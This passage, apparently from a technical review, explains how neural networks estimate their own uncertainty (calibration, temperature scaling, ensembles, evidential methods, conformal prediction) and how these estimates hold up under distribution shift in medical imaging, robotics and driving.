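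The strongest objection applies more to race than to sex. Yang and colleagues note that race may affect the diseases they studied only indirectly, for example through income, and that such links vary between places and over time. A correction for race that is right in Boston could be wrong in another city, and it would treat a wealthy patient as if they shared the average circumstances of their group. Equal totals can also conceal unequal treatment. Ferrara describes models that favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so the effects cancel out on average but individuals still face different rules. Where the real cause is known, measuring it directly is safer, as with skin tone in pulse oximetry.

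Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi (2019), in *Eliminating Latent Discrimination*, include the sensitive trait during training and leave it out when the model makes decisions. If a model learns from records that include race, it can attribute a racial difference to race itself instead of to a stand-in such as postcode. Developers can then give everyone the same value for race when the model is used. This is practical for a table of separate entries, but much harder for an X-ray, where information about race is spread across the image and nobody knows which features to mask.

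## How does a neural network estimate its own uncertainty?

Even after developers narrow the gaps between groups, a model still makes mistakes, so the people and machines that act on its output need some indication of which outputs to doubt. Developers can correct the scores a network already produces, compare the outputs of several networks, or use held-out cases to turn a single answer into a set or a range. These methods rest on different assumptions, and some need several times the computation of the network alone.

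### Why a score is not automatically a probability

A network that chooses between k diagnoses first produces a number for each one, called a logit, which can be positive or negative. The softmax function then converts the logits z₁ to zₖ into scores that lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₖ)).

Softmax converts logits of 4, 2 and 1, for example, into scores of 84%, 11% and 4%. But it converts any three numbers into positive scores that add up to 100%, so a score of 84% does not show that 84% of diagnoses with that score are correct.

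Ordinary training can push the scores too high. The usual loss for one example is −log p, where p is the score of the correct label. Once a network classifies almost every training image correctly, training can still reduce the loss by raising those scores from 0.95 towards 1. The network then gives similarly high scores to new images, even though it makes more mistakes on them. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reports this effect in a 110-layer network that sorted small photographs into 100 categories. Late in training, its error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27%, but its loss on the same images rose because its probabilities were getting worse.

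Researchers usually measure the mismatch with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort predictions into bins by confidence, which here means the score of the chosen label. In each bin they compare the average confidence with the share of correct predictions, and then they average the differences, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = sum over bins of (cases in bin / all cases) × |share correct − average confidence|.

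Suppose a network classifies 100 scans. For 60 of them, its average confidence is 95%, but it classifies only 51 correctly (85%). For the other 40, its average confidence is 70%, and it classifies 26 correctly (65%). Weighting each gap by its share of the scans gives an ECE of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5, or 8 percentage points. Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 16.5 points for the 110-layer network and 4.9 for an older network with five layers.

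That result no longer describes networks in general. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, report that newer designs are often better calibrated without any correction, citing *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021). They also warn that ECE depends on the choice of bins. If a network is right 95% of the time when its confidence is 85%, and 85% of the time when its confidence is 95%, a single bin from 80% to 100% can show no error, while two narrower bins show an error of 10 points. A low ECE also doesn't make a model useful. If 70% of patients are healthy, a model that predicts "healthy" with 70% confidence for everyone has an ECE of zero but never identifies a patient who is ill.

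### Correcting the scores with one number

The simplest correction, temperature scaling, divides every logit by the same number T before applying softmax:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + … + exp(zₖ/T)).

A temperature above 1 makes the scores more even, and a temperature below 1 makes them more extreme.

| | Diagnosis A | Diagnosis B | Diagnosis C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 4 | 2 | 1 |
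| Score with T = 0.5 | 98% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Score with T = 1 (no correction) | 84% | 11% | 4% |
| Score with T = 2 | 63% | 23% | 14% |

Developers choose the T that gives the lowest loss on held-out cases. The search takes a fraction of a second because the network's weights stay fixed. Changing T never reorders the diagnoses, so accuracy stays the same. For the 110-layer network, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.5 to 1.3 points. Guo and colleagues also tried a more flexible correction with about 10,000 adjustable numbers, but it fitted the held-out images too closely and raised the ECE to 25.5.

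A single temperature, T, can only correct errors that all run in the same direction. If a network is overconfident about rare tumours and underconfident about common ones, no value of T fixes both. Temperature scaling also does not detect inputs that are unlike the training data, since it only rescales the network's logits.

### Averaging over many possible networks

Ordinary training ends with one set of weights, although many other sets would fit the training data about as well. A Bayesian neural network takes the others into account. The developer chooses a prior, which is a probability distribution over weights before any training. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the training data D to give a posterior distribution, p(w | D), in which weights that fit the data are more probable. The prediction for an input x is the average over this distribution:

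p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw.

Nobody can calculate this integral exactly for a large network, so engineers draw several sets of weights from an approximate posterior and average the resulting predictions. They can also compare the predictions to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, as in this invented example of two scans and four sets of weights. Entropy measures the uncertainty of a yes-or-no score in bits. It is 0 for a score of 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 bit for a score of 0.5.

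| | Scan A | Scan B |
|---|---|---|
| Four scores for "malignant" | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 |
| Average score | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Entropy of the average score (total uncertainty) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average entropy of the four scores (aleatoric) | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Difference (epistemic) | 0.00 | 0.92 |

The average score of 0.50 does not distinguish scan A from scan B. For scan A, every set of weights scores the image as ambiguous, so a sharper scan would help more than extra training data. For scan B, each set gives a near-certain answer but the answers conflict, which suggests that the training data contained too few scans of this kind.

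The amount of computing needed depends on how engineers approximate the posterior. Variational inference learns an average and a spread for every weight, which doubles the number of values to train. Markov chain Monte Carlo, which generates sets of weights one after another, follows the true posterior more closely but needs far more computing. The Laplace approximation fits a bell curve around the weights of a trained network, and engineers often apply it to the last layer alone to save time. Most of the approximations that need less computing cover only weights close to one solution, so they miss other solutions that fit the data equally well and tend to understate epistemic uncertainty. The results also depend on the prior, which developers often choose for convenience rather than because they have reason to believe it.

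Monte Carlo dropout estimates uncertainty by running the same input through one network many times. Many networks already use dropout during training, which switches off a random share of the internal units in each round so that the network does not come to depend on a few of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off when training ends. In Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, run the same scan through the network perhaps 30 times, and use the average as the prediction and the spread as the uncertainty. This needs no extra training, but each prediction takes 30 runs. The spread also depends on the dropout rate, so a developer who changes the rate to improve accuracy also changes the uncertainty reported on the same data. Gillis and Trappenberg conclude that the method tends to understate epistemic uncertainty, particularly for inputs far from the training data.

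### Deep ensembles

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) introduces a method that needs no posterior. Several networks, five by default, are trained separately on the same full data set. Each network starts from different random weights and receives the examples in a different order. The ensemble's prediction is the average of the networks' predictions.

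To estimate a quantity such as a tumour's volume, each network produces two outputs, a mean μ and a variance σ². If the true value is y, the loss for one example is, apart from a constant,

½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²).

A large variance reduces the second term when the estimate is far from the truth, but it increases the first term. Training therefore favours variances that match the size of the network's actual errors. For the ensemble as a whole, the total variance has two parts:

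total variance = average of the networks' variances + variance of the networks' means.

The average of the variances estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of the means estimates epistemic uncertainty. In the invented example below, an ensemble estimates the volumes of two tumours, the second in a patient with unusual anatomy.

| | Usual anatomy | Unusual anatomy |
|---|---|---|
| Five estimates (ml) | 18, 19, 20, 21, 22 | 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 |
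| Average of the variances | 4 | 4 |
| Variance of the means | 2 | 50 |
| Total variance | 6 | 54 |
| Standard deviation (ml) | 2.4 | 7.3 |

Ensembles work because networks with different starting points usually end up with quite different solutions, which agree where the training examples constrain them and can differ elsewhere. Gillis and Trappenberg describe ensembles as the standard for judging other methods, although their advantage shrinks once the individual networks are well calibrated. But if radiologists overlooked the same kind of tumour throughout the training set, the networks may all learn the same mistake, and the ensemble will report little uncertainty about it.

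Five networks also need five times the computing and memory of one, a serious burden in a vehicle that must process many images a second. Some versions reduce this burden by sharing most of the weights between the members, but the members may then make nearly the same predictions. Researchers found that the members of one such design, BatchEnsemble, behaved almost like a single network. A more successful alternative, SNGP, uses one network and constrains its layers so that inputs that differ greatly from the training data also have different internal representations. It matched a deep ensemble's calibration and detection of unfamiliar inputs with little more computing than one run of a single network.

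### Evidential regression

Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, tried to obtain both kinds of uncertainty from one run of one network. For each quantity, the network outputs four numbers, γ, ν, α and β, which together describe a distribution over possible means and variances. The three results follow directly:

- prediction = γ
- aleatoric variance = β / (α − 1)
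- epistemic variance = β / (ν(α − 1))

The number ν acts as a count of earlier measurements that support the prediction, so a larger ν means less epistemic uncertainty. The loss rewards a good fit to the training data and adds a penalty proportional to |y − γ| × (2ν + α), which discourages strong evidence for wrong predictions. On nine small benchmarks, a prediction took about 1 millisecond, compared with 3 to 4 for dropout or an ensemble with five samples run in parallel. Accuracy was competitive with both.

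The split between the two kinds of uncertainty is much less reliable. Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022) pointed out in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* that the fit to the data depends only on γ, α and the combination β(1 + ν)/(να). Many pairs of ν and β give the same combination. In each row below, α is 3 and the combination equals 4, so all three rows fit any training data equally well.

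| ν | β | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 1.09 | 0.55 | 5.45 | 6 |

The data can therefore determine the total uncertainty but not how much of it is epistemic. The penalty does not determine this share either, because wherever the network makes any error, the penalty is lowest at the smallest possible ν. A developer who used the epistemic figure to decide whether to collect more scans could easily reach the wrong conclusion.

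In practice, the method often gives plausible results, with higher epistemic uncertainty estimates where training data are sparse. Meinert and colleagues found that this happens because training lowers ν faster where the network's early errors are large, so the final value partly depends on how quickly the network learned that region. They concluded that relative changes in the epistemic estimate can be informative, but its size cannot be taken literally.

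Evidential methods for classification have related problems. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) analyses them alongside methods for regression and counts. One of its theorems, reviewed in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024), shows that the best solution under a common classification loss has no epistemic uncertainty when the loss lacks a penalty term. If a penalty is added, the reported uncertainty depends partly on the penalty strength the developer chooses.

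Recent tests support the critics. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, compared many uncertainty methods on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The two evidential classifiers were consistently worse than an ordinary single network at identifying likely mistakes, and among the worst methods at recognising unfamiliar images.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Softmax has to divide 100% between the known categories, even if the input belongs to none of them. A network trained to tell pneumonia from healthy lungs will still produce two scores for an X-ray of a knee. Out-of-distribution detection adds a separate check that calculates how unfamiliar each input is and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a chosen threshold.

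A system can measure how unfamiliar an image is by how much the networks in an ensemble disagree about it. It can also do this with a single network. Developers run the training images through the network, record its internal signals just before the last layer, and model how these signals are distributed. The system then measures how far a new image's signals lie from those of the training images.

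Hofman and colleagues tested whether epistemic uncertainty was higher for photographs of textures, plants and animals from two other collections than for ImageNet photographs. Deep ensembles did clearly better than the single network on this test, so their extra computation is easiest to justify where unfamiliar inputs are the main concern. The photographs from the other collections differed considerably from those in ImageNet, and unfamiliar inputs that closely resemble a known category are harder to detect.

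According to the National Academies, a detector of unfamiliar inputs can work only if the network's internal signals for a new kind of object differ from its signals for known objects. For example, a network that has learned to tell cyclists from pedestrians mainly by the presence of wheels may produce much the same signals for a wheelchair user as for a cyclist, and the detector will then fail to flag the wheelchair user as unfamiliar. Some developers add examples of unfamiliar inputs to the training set, but this helps only if those examples resemble the inputs the system later receives.

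### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction works with any network and, unlike the methods described so far, gives a guarantee about how often the network's answer is right. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains the most common version, split conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible answers instead of one.

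1. Set aside n labelled cases that played no part in training. These are the calibration cases.
2. For each case, calculate s = 1 − p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct diagnosis. A high s means that the network did badly.
3. Choose a tolerated error rate α. Multiply n + 1 by 1 − α, round up to a whole number r, and find the r-th smallest value of s. Call it q.
4. For a new patient, keep every diagnosis for which 1 − p is no more than q.

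With 99 calibration cases and a tolerated error rate of 10%, r is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest value is 0.82, the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.18. The set contains two diagnoses for a patient whose four possible diagnoses have probabilities of 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, and only one for a patient with one diagnosis at 0.95.

To prove this, suppose that the 99 calibration patients and the new patient are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 patients is equally probable. The new patient's correct diagnosis also has a value of s, which is still unknown. Leaving ties aside, this value is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks from smallest to largest. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case it is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration value and the correct diagnosis is in the set.

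This argument holds even for a poor network, but such a network gets a high q, and its sets contain so many diagnoses that they are of little use to a doctor. The simple rule above can also produce an empty set, for example when a patient has six equally likely diagnoses, each with a probability of only 17%. Another rule, adaptive prediction sets, avoids this by adding diagnoses from the most to the least likely until their combined probability reaches a calibrated total.

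The argument requires exchangeability. Random patients from the same hospital in the same period approximately satisfy it, but a new scanner or a different mix of patients can violate it, and then the guarantee no longer holds.

The guarantee also holds only on average over patients, so the 10% of misses may fall mostly on difficult cases or on one group. Hofman and colleagues checked this with images labelled by several people, which let them estimate each label's probability for each image. On one data set, four conformal methods each had about 90% coverage overall, but only 74% to 79% of the images had a prediction set that contained the right label with a probability of at least 90%.

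Coverage also varies with the choice of calibration cases. With 99 cases, it has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so one hospital might get 87% and another 93% from the same network and procedure. With 1,000, it is typically between 88% and 92%. Full conformal prediction needs no separate calibration cases, but it must refit the classifier for every possible label of every new image. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu, 2026) reduced the extra time to about 30 milliseconds per ImageNet image by ruling out unlikely labels first and refitting only a simple classifier on top of a fixed network.

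When a network predicts a number, conformal prediction can use the uncertainty estimates from the other methods. For example, an ensemble may estimate a tumour's volume as f, with standard deviation u. Developers calculate |y − f|/u for each calibration case, where y is the true volume, and find q as before. The interval for a new patient is f ± q × u. If q is 1.8, the interval is 20 ± 4.4 ml for the patient with usual anatomy and 20 ± 13.2 ml for the other patient. Patients with a larger u get wider intervals, and q scales all the intervals to fit the errors in the calibration cases.

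The same ranking argument can be used to set the threshold for an out-of-distribution alarm so that, on average, no more than a chosen share of familiar inputs triggers it. This guarantee does not limit how many unfamiliar inputs the alarm misses. Angelopoulos and Bates illustrate the method with a filter for online comments that treats toxic comments as the unfamiliar inputs. When they allowed false alarms on 10% of harmless comments, the filter caught 70% of the toxic ones.

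### Withholding an answer

A model that can abstain usually answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. A risk-coverage curve shows the effect of each possible threshold. Coverage here means the share of cases that the model answers, not how often a prediction set contains the truth. Risk is the error rate among the answered cases.

To draw the curve, developers sort test cases by confidence and remove the least confident ones step by step. The table gives an invented example with 1,000 scans.

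| Share of scans answered (coverage) | Scans left to a radiologist | Errors among answered scans | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 100 | 10% |
| 90% | 100 | 54 | 6% |
| 70% | 300 | 21 | 3% |
| 50% | 500 | 5 | 1% |

If the 100 errors had the 100 lowest confidence scores, the risk would be zero at 90% coverage. If confidence were unrelated to errors, the risk would stay at 10% however many scans the model left to the radiologist. Calibration does not affect the curve as long as the cases stay in the same order. For yes-or-no questions, temperature scaling never changes that order, so it can make the stated probabilities correct without helping the model abstain on the right cases. Developers therefore have to check calibration and the order of the cases separately.

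Methods that need more computation help less here than they do with unfamiliar inputs. When Hofman and colleagues let models abstain on ImageNet photographs, a single ordinary network was highly competitive, and only some ensemble-based methods beat it. If a hospital mostly sees the kinds of scans its network was trained on, the network's own scores may be enough to decide which ones to pass to a doctor.

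A low error rate on test cases can be luck, particularly if a developer tries many thresholds and keeps the best. Angelopoulos and Bates therefore calculate an upper confidence limit for the error rate at each threshold. They start from the strictest threshold and relax it only as long as this limit stays below the tolerated rate. This approach needs a lot of data when the requirement is strict. Sicking and colleagues give the example of a 99.5% requirement for CT scans. To show with 95% confidence that no more than 0.5% of answers are wrong, a developer would need about 600 answered test scans with no errors, or about 950 with one error. They also give the example of a factory inspection system that may let through fewer than one defective product in 10,000, which by the same calculation would need about 30,000 products inspected without an error.

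### Boxes, paths and actions

Diagnoses come from a fixed list, so a network can give each one a probability. A pedestrian detector has to report both whether a person is there and where each edge of the box around them lies. If it misses someone, it produces no box, so the car's system receives no score for that person. Some outputs are more complex, such as the surface of a tumour or the future paths of every car, cyclist and pedestrian near a vehicle. According to the National Academies, engineers have no general methods for representing or calibrating uncertainty about such outputs.

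A common shortcut treats the output as a list of numbers and describes its uncertainty with a bell curve that has one dimension per number, but the National Academies note that this often fits poorly. Suppose a pedestrian at the kerb is equally likely to stay there or to be four metres into the road three seconds from now. A bell curve with the right average and spread is centred two metres into the road, so its most likely position is one where the pedestrian will not be.

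Errors also accumulate along a path. If a system predicts a pedestrian's position at ten future moments and gives each prediction a region with 90% coverage, the pedestrian stays inside all ten regions only about 35% of the time if the misses are independent. Real misses tend to occur together, so the true figure is probably higher, but the developer doesn't know by how much. Regions with 99% coverage would guarantee at least 90% coverage for the whole path, but they might be so large that the car would rarely find a clear way through.

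Successive moments are not exchangeable either, because a car's surroundings now depend on where it was a second ago. Angelopoulos and Bates dealt with a similar problem in weather data by calculating q from only recent forecasts. Coverage recovered quickly after an abrupt change in the data, but they could not give a formal guarantee. A pedestrian's true path is known within seconds of the prediction, whereas someone has to draw the correct outline of a tumour by hand. The National Academies point out that simple corrections, such as a temperature, can therefore be adjusted while a vehicle is operating.

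Conformal methods can control some errors when a network outlines objects in images. Angelopoulos and Bates chose a threshold for marking pixels in images of gut polyps so that the model missed no more than 10% of a polyp's pixels on average. That average could mean that the model missed a thin strip of every polyp, or that it missed one polyp in ten completely, and the second case is far more dangerous for the patient.

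Robot actions are also difficult because there may be no single correct one. A robot can pass a standing person safely on the left or on the right, but the average of the two paths runs into the person. A set that contains both actions is correct, but the robot still has to choose one and stick to it. Its choice changes what its sensors record next. Calibration cases collected while a different program controlled the robot may therefore not be exchangeable with the situations that result from the robot's own choices.

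## Do uncertainty estimates hold up when conditions change?

Uncertainty estimates matter most when an input is unlike the training data, because the output is then most likely to be wrong. But developers usually fit and check these estimates on held-out examples that resemble the training data. When researchers change the conditions, the estimates nearly always get worse, though much less with some methods than with others.

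### Why unfamiliar inputs are tested least

Measuring calibration takes many cases with known answers, which are easiest to get from the data set that supplied the training examples. Unfamiliar inputs are rare there, so even very poor calibration on them barely changes the overall calibration error. Suppose 10 of 1,000 test scans show a condition absent from the training set. The network's average confidence on these ten is 95%, but it gets only two right, so its calibration error on them is 75 percentage points. If it is perfectly calibrated on the other 990 scans, its overall calibration error is only 0.75 points.

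Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that some unfamiliar inputs have no correct label, so researchers can check only whether the model's confidence falls. Confidence often doesn't fall enough. In a test that mixed DNA from ten known and 60 unknown kinds of bacteria, even the best method was right less than 65% of the time when its confidence was 90% or more.

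An input can also lose information without looking unusual. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) distinguishes this from ordinary distribution shift, in which the input changes but still determines the answer. For example, a grainy video of a crossing still shows the pedestrian. If the few frames that show the pedestrian are missing, the remaining frames may look normal, and a detector of unfamiliar images may not flag them.

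### From distorted photographs to new hospitals

Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison of uncertainty methods when the test data differ from the training data. They trained networks on ordinary photographs and tested them on 80 distorted versions of the test set, made by applying 16 effects, such as blur, at five strengths each. The table gives the calibration error on ImageNet in percentage points, with the median and upper quartile taken across the distorted versions.

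| Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 5.7 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 3.1 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1.7 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 2.2 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Every method got worse as the distortions grew stronger, and good calibration on clean images did not usually carry over to distorted ones. Ensembles did best on most measures, and five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger ensemble. Size alone does not explain the ensembles' advantage, since doubling the filters in a single network did not improve its calibration under medium or strong distortion. On handwritten digits, however, variational inference beat the ensembles, but the researchers could not get it to work well on larger data sets.

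Because artificial blur doesn't reproduce the effect of a new scanner well, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) used real changes in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* These included different mammography machines, different stains on tissue samples, and chest X-rays from another hospital. They trained 420 models on eight tasks, four of them medical. Ensembles again improved calibration under shift, as did starting from a foundation model, a network already trained on a very large general dataset. Combining the two worked best.

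Adding a few unrelated images when fitting the temperature also helped single networks. Roschewitz and colleagues used photographs of textures, about one for every ten calibration images. Calibration under shift improved on all eight tasks, but on some it got worse for familiar images. A likely reason is that no diagnosis is right for a photograph of a brick wall, so the fitted temperature rises and lowers confidence on every image. Lower confidence helps on shifted images, where networks tend to be overconfident, but it can make the scores on familiar images too low. With ensembles, adding the textures often made calibration worse, perhaps because averaging already lowers confidence.

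*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that correcting confidence scores with methods such as temperature scaling improved the calibration of recent image networks under mild distortion, but could make it worse than no correction under severe distortion. This can happen when a network is underconfident on familiar images. The fitted temperature is then below 1, which raises confidence on every image, including distorted ones where it may already be too high.

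In other cases the correction does nothing. Another 2026 paper titled *Beyond Accuracy*, this one about satellite images, tested temperature scaling under heavy cloud. The calibration error was 40.0 points before scaling and 40.3 after, because the researchers had fitted the temperature on clear images. Ensembles helped only partly. Replacing the last layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its training examples, roughly halved the overconfidence at similar accuracy.

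Gillis and Trappenberg conclude that a model's calibration on familiar data only weakly predicts its calibration when the data change. If a hospital buys a new scanner, the old calibration figures are therefore a poor guide to how well calibrated the model is on the new images. Staff would have to label a sample of those images and measure calibration again before relying on the model's scores to decide which patients a doctor sees.

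### A 90% guarantee that covered a quarter of patients

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage only if new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) shows how far coverage can fall when they are not. Eniolade trained five models to detect chronic kidney disease from records collected at a hospital in India, then applied them to patients in Boston. The models were logistic regression, a random forest, boosted trees, a support vector machine and naive Bayes, so none was a neural network.

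| | India | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 400 (61 for testing) | 97 |
| Share with kidney disease | 62.5% | 23.7% |
| Inputs available | 24 of 24 | 17 of 24 |
| AUROC | 1.00 | 0.48 to 0.58 |
| Coverage of sets aimed at 90% | 80% to 98% | 21% to 25% |

Eniolade filled in the seven missing inputs with typical values from the Indian data, so those inputs carried no information about individual patients. He calls the experiment a stress test, not a validation. The Boston records are a small sample released for practising with the data.

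The coverage figures mostly reflect models that had stopped working. The logistic regression gave every Boston patient a single diagnosis, and its coverage of 23.7% is exactly what it would have achieved by calling everyone ill. The study therefore can't show how much coverage a sound model would lose at a new hospital, but it does show that the prediction sets may give no warning when a model fails. Naive Bayes gave a single diagnosis to 99% of the Boston patients and was wrong about three-quarters of the time, yet its output would have looked as definite to a doctor as it did in India. The boosted trees returned an empty set for about half of the patients, which staff could at least have noticed.

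### Detecting a shift does not measure the damage

A hospital could run software that compares incoming data with the training data and raises an alarm when they differ. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) tested whether such alarms indicate how much coverage will fall. He used boosted trees, again not neural networks, on eight supply-chain tasks such as predicting an order's payment terms. He trained the models on records made before February 2020, calibrated the prediction sets on records from the next six months, and tested them on later records. All eight tasks therefore went through the same disruption from covid.

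Coverage fell by between 0.1 and 77.1 percentage points. It stayed at 99.9% when the model predicted the sales office, but dropped from 90.8% to 13.7% for payment terms. Three standard shift detectors detected a shift on all eight tasks, but the strength of their signals was almost unrelated to the loss of coverage (a rank correlation of 0.19 at most). This may be partly because each test set had at least 88,000 records, enough for a detector to pick up differences too small to matter.

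A model's reliance on a single input was a better guide to how much coverage it would lose. Two of the models that failed worst depended mainly on the order's document number, and almost none of the later numbers had appeared in the training data. Across 16 tasks from nine fields, the correlation between this reliance and the loss of coverage was 0.85. Lee found only a weak, non-significant link for neural networks, so developers of image models can't use this reliance as a test.

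In the worst cases the prediction sets became smaller as coverage collapsed, so the models looked more certain while they were failing. An alarm about changed data is a reason to check a medical model, but staff can't tell from the alarm alone whether the model is still safe to use. To judge that, they need the correct answers for some of the new patients.

### Repairs and the data they need

Weighted conformal prediction, which Lee traces to work by Tibshirani and colleagues in 2019, adjusts for a different mix of cases. Suppose that 20% of the calibration patients are over 70, compared with 60% at a new hospital. Each older patient counts three times (60/20) and each younger patient counts half (40/80), and developers choose a cut-off that covers 90% of the total weight, with a small allowance for the new patient. The method needs inputs from the new hospital but no diagnoses. It assumes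 that a given input still implies the same chance of disease, and it can't help with kinds of patients missing from the calibration set, because it has none to reweight.

Weights also cannot fix a model whose scores no longer separate ill patients from healthy ones. If the scores carry no information, the model's best single answer is "healthy", which is right for the 76.3% of patients in the Boston data who were healthy. To reach 90% coverage, it would have to list both "ill" and "healthy" for at least 58% of patients, and a doctor would learn nothing about those patients from the model.

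Adaptive conformal inference, introduced by Gibbs and Candès in 2021, learns from its own misses. After each case it changes the tolerated error rate α by the rule

new α = old α + γ × (target − miss),

where "miss" is 1 if the set left out the truth and 0 if it did not. With a target of 10% and γ at 0.01, a miss lowers α by 0.9 percentage points, which makes the next set larger, and a hit raises it by 0.1. The changes cancel out when one set in ten misses, so the long-run average approaches the target under any kind of shift.

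The method needs the true answer soon after each prediction, but a hospital may wait months to learn whether a patient had cancer. The method also adjusts only after errors have occurred. If coverage suddenly fell to 25% and stayed there, α would take about 15 patients to reach zero, where the set contains every diagnosis. By then, 11 or 12 of those patients would have received a set that omitted the correct diagnosis.

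The other drawback is that the sets can become large. In Lee's three worst tasks, the adaptive method recovered 48 to 72 points of coverage, but for one of them the sets grew to include 74% to 89% of the 459 possible answers. Retraining every three months, which needs new labelled data, raised coverage by 19 points on one task and barely changed it on another. The 19-point gain came from a single run and was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

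Local recalibration enlarges the region of possible outcomes only where errors are larger, so it needs calibration cases from each kind of surroundings. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) applies it to a robot whose movements are harder to predict in some places than in others, and uses camera images to tell the places apart. With standard conformal prediction, the regions were too large for the planner to avoid obstacles, and every plan ended in a collision. With local methods, the robot slowed down where uncertainty was high and reached all its goals safely. The guarantee covers only one step ahead, so the safety of whole routes was shown only by experiment.

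Developers can also use training to prepare a model for shift. *ELLIPSE* (2026) describes a robot navigation system trained on both original and artificially varied scenes. A version trained without the varied scenes hit obstacles because it assigned high confidence to wrong predictions. Calibrating that version on varied scenes afterwards raised its coverage but made its prediction regions much larger, which could leave a robot no clear path between people.

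### Robots that follow instructions

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs robot movements. *SAFE* (2025) cites success rates of 80% to 90% on training tasks and 30% to 60% on new ones, so a robot that works near people needs to stop or call for help when it is about to fail.

The probabilities that such a model assigns to its own actions are poor predictors of failure. In simulation, they separated failed runs from successful ones with an average AUROC of 0.48 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. *SAFE* instead trains a small extra network to predict failure from the model's internal signals. This network reached 0.81 to 0.82 on known tasks and 0.77 to 0.78 on new ones, and added less than 1% to the computing time.

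*SAFE* sets its alarm threshold with conformal prediction on successful runs. This limits false alarms but not missed failures, which are more dangerous to anyone standing next to the robot.

The limit on false alarms also depends on familiar conditions. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested a *SAFE* detector on a real robot with clutter, different lighting, new objects and reworded instructions. They then expanded the detector's training and calibration data to include runs with similar changes. The table gives the F1-score, which combines missed failures and false alarms, for two robot models, averaged over nine alarm settings.

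| | π₀ | π₀-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| *SAFE* | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| *SAFE* with changed runs added | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Always predicting failure | 0.73 | 0.77 |

The extra runs helped both models, but for π₀ every detector had a lower F1 score than a rule that always predicts failure. The comparison is a little unfair to the detectors, because F1 gives no credit for leaving a successful run alone, and a robot that always stopped would be safe but never finish a task. The low scores still mean that the π₀ detectors missed many failures at typical settings.

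*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) tests an alarm that goes off when two separately fine-tuned copies of the robot's network disagree about how to move. The share of failures caught and the share of successful runs left alone averaged 72%, compared with 64% for the best earlier method and 50% for chance. The alarm left 81% of successful runs alone, compared with 58% and 54% for two detectors of unfamiliar images. Robots can often cope with an unfamiliar background, so unfamiliarity by itself is a poor sign of failure, much as Lee found for coverage.

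If the 72% and 81% cover the same tests, the alarm caught about 63% of failures. On the real robot, four copies did better than two (78% against 73%), but they delayed each decision by 251 milliseconds instead of 89. An arm moving at one metre per second travels 25 centimetres during the longer delay. An alarm that misses a third of failures can add protection, but people near the robot still need speed and force limits that work without it.

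### Uncertainty in driving systems

In many driving systems, one part labels the objects around the car, another predicts where they will go, and a planner chooses a path. If each part passes on only its best guess, the uncertainty is lost, as it was in Tempe. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) compared two systems on nuPlan, a driving simulation benchmark. The system that passed on its uncertainty about object labels handled complex scenes better.

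The predicted uncertainty also has to roughly match the real errors. In *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026), a planner had to get past pedestrians whose movements came from real recordings. It succeeded more often when the match was close, but small improvements in calibration made no noticeable difference. More accurate position predictions did not necessarily lead to better plans. When the uncertainty was accurate, the planner sometimes took a longer route or waited for people to pass, which delays passengers but protects pedestrians.

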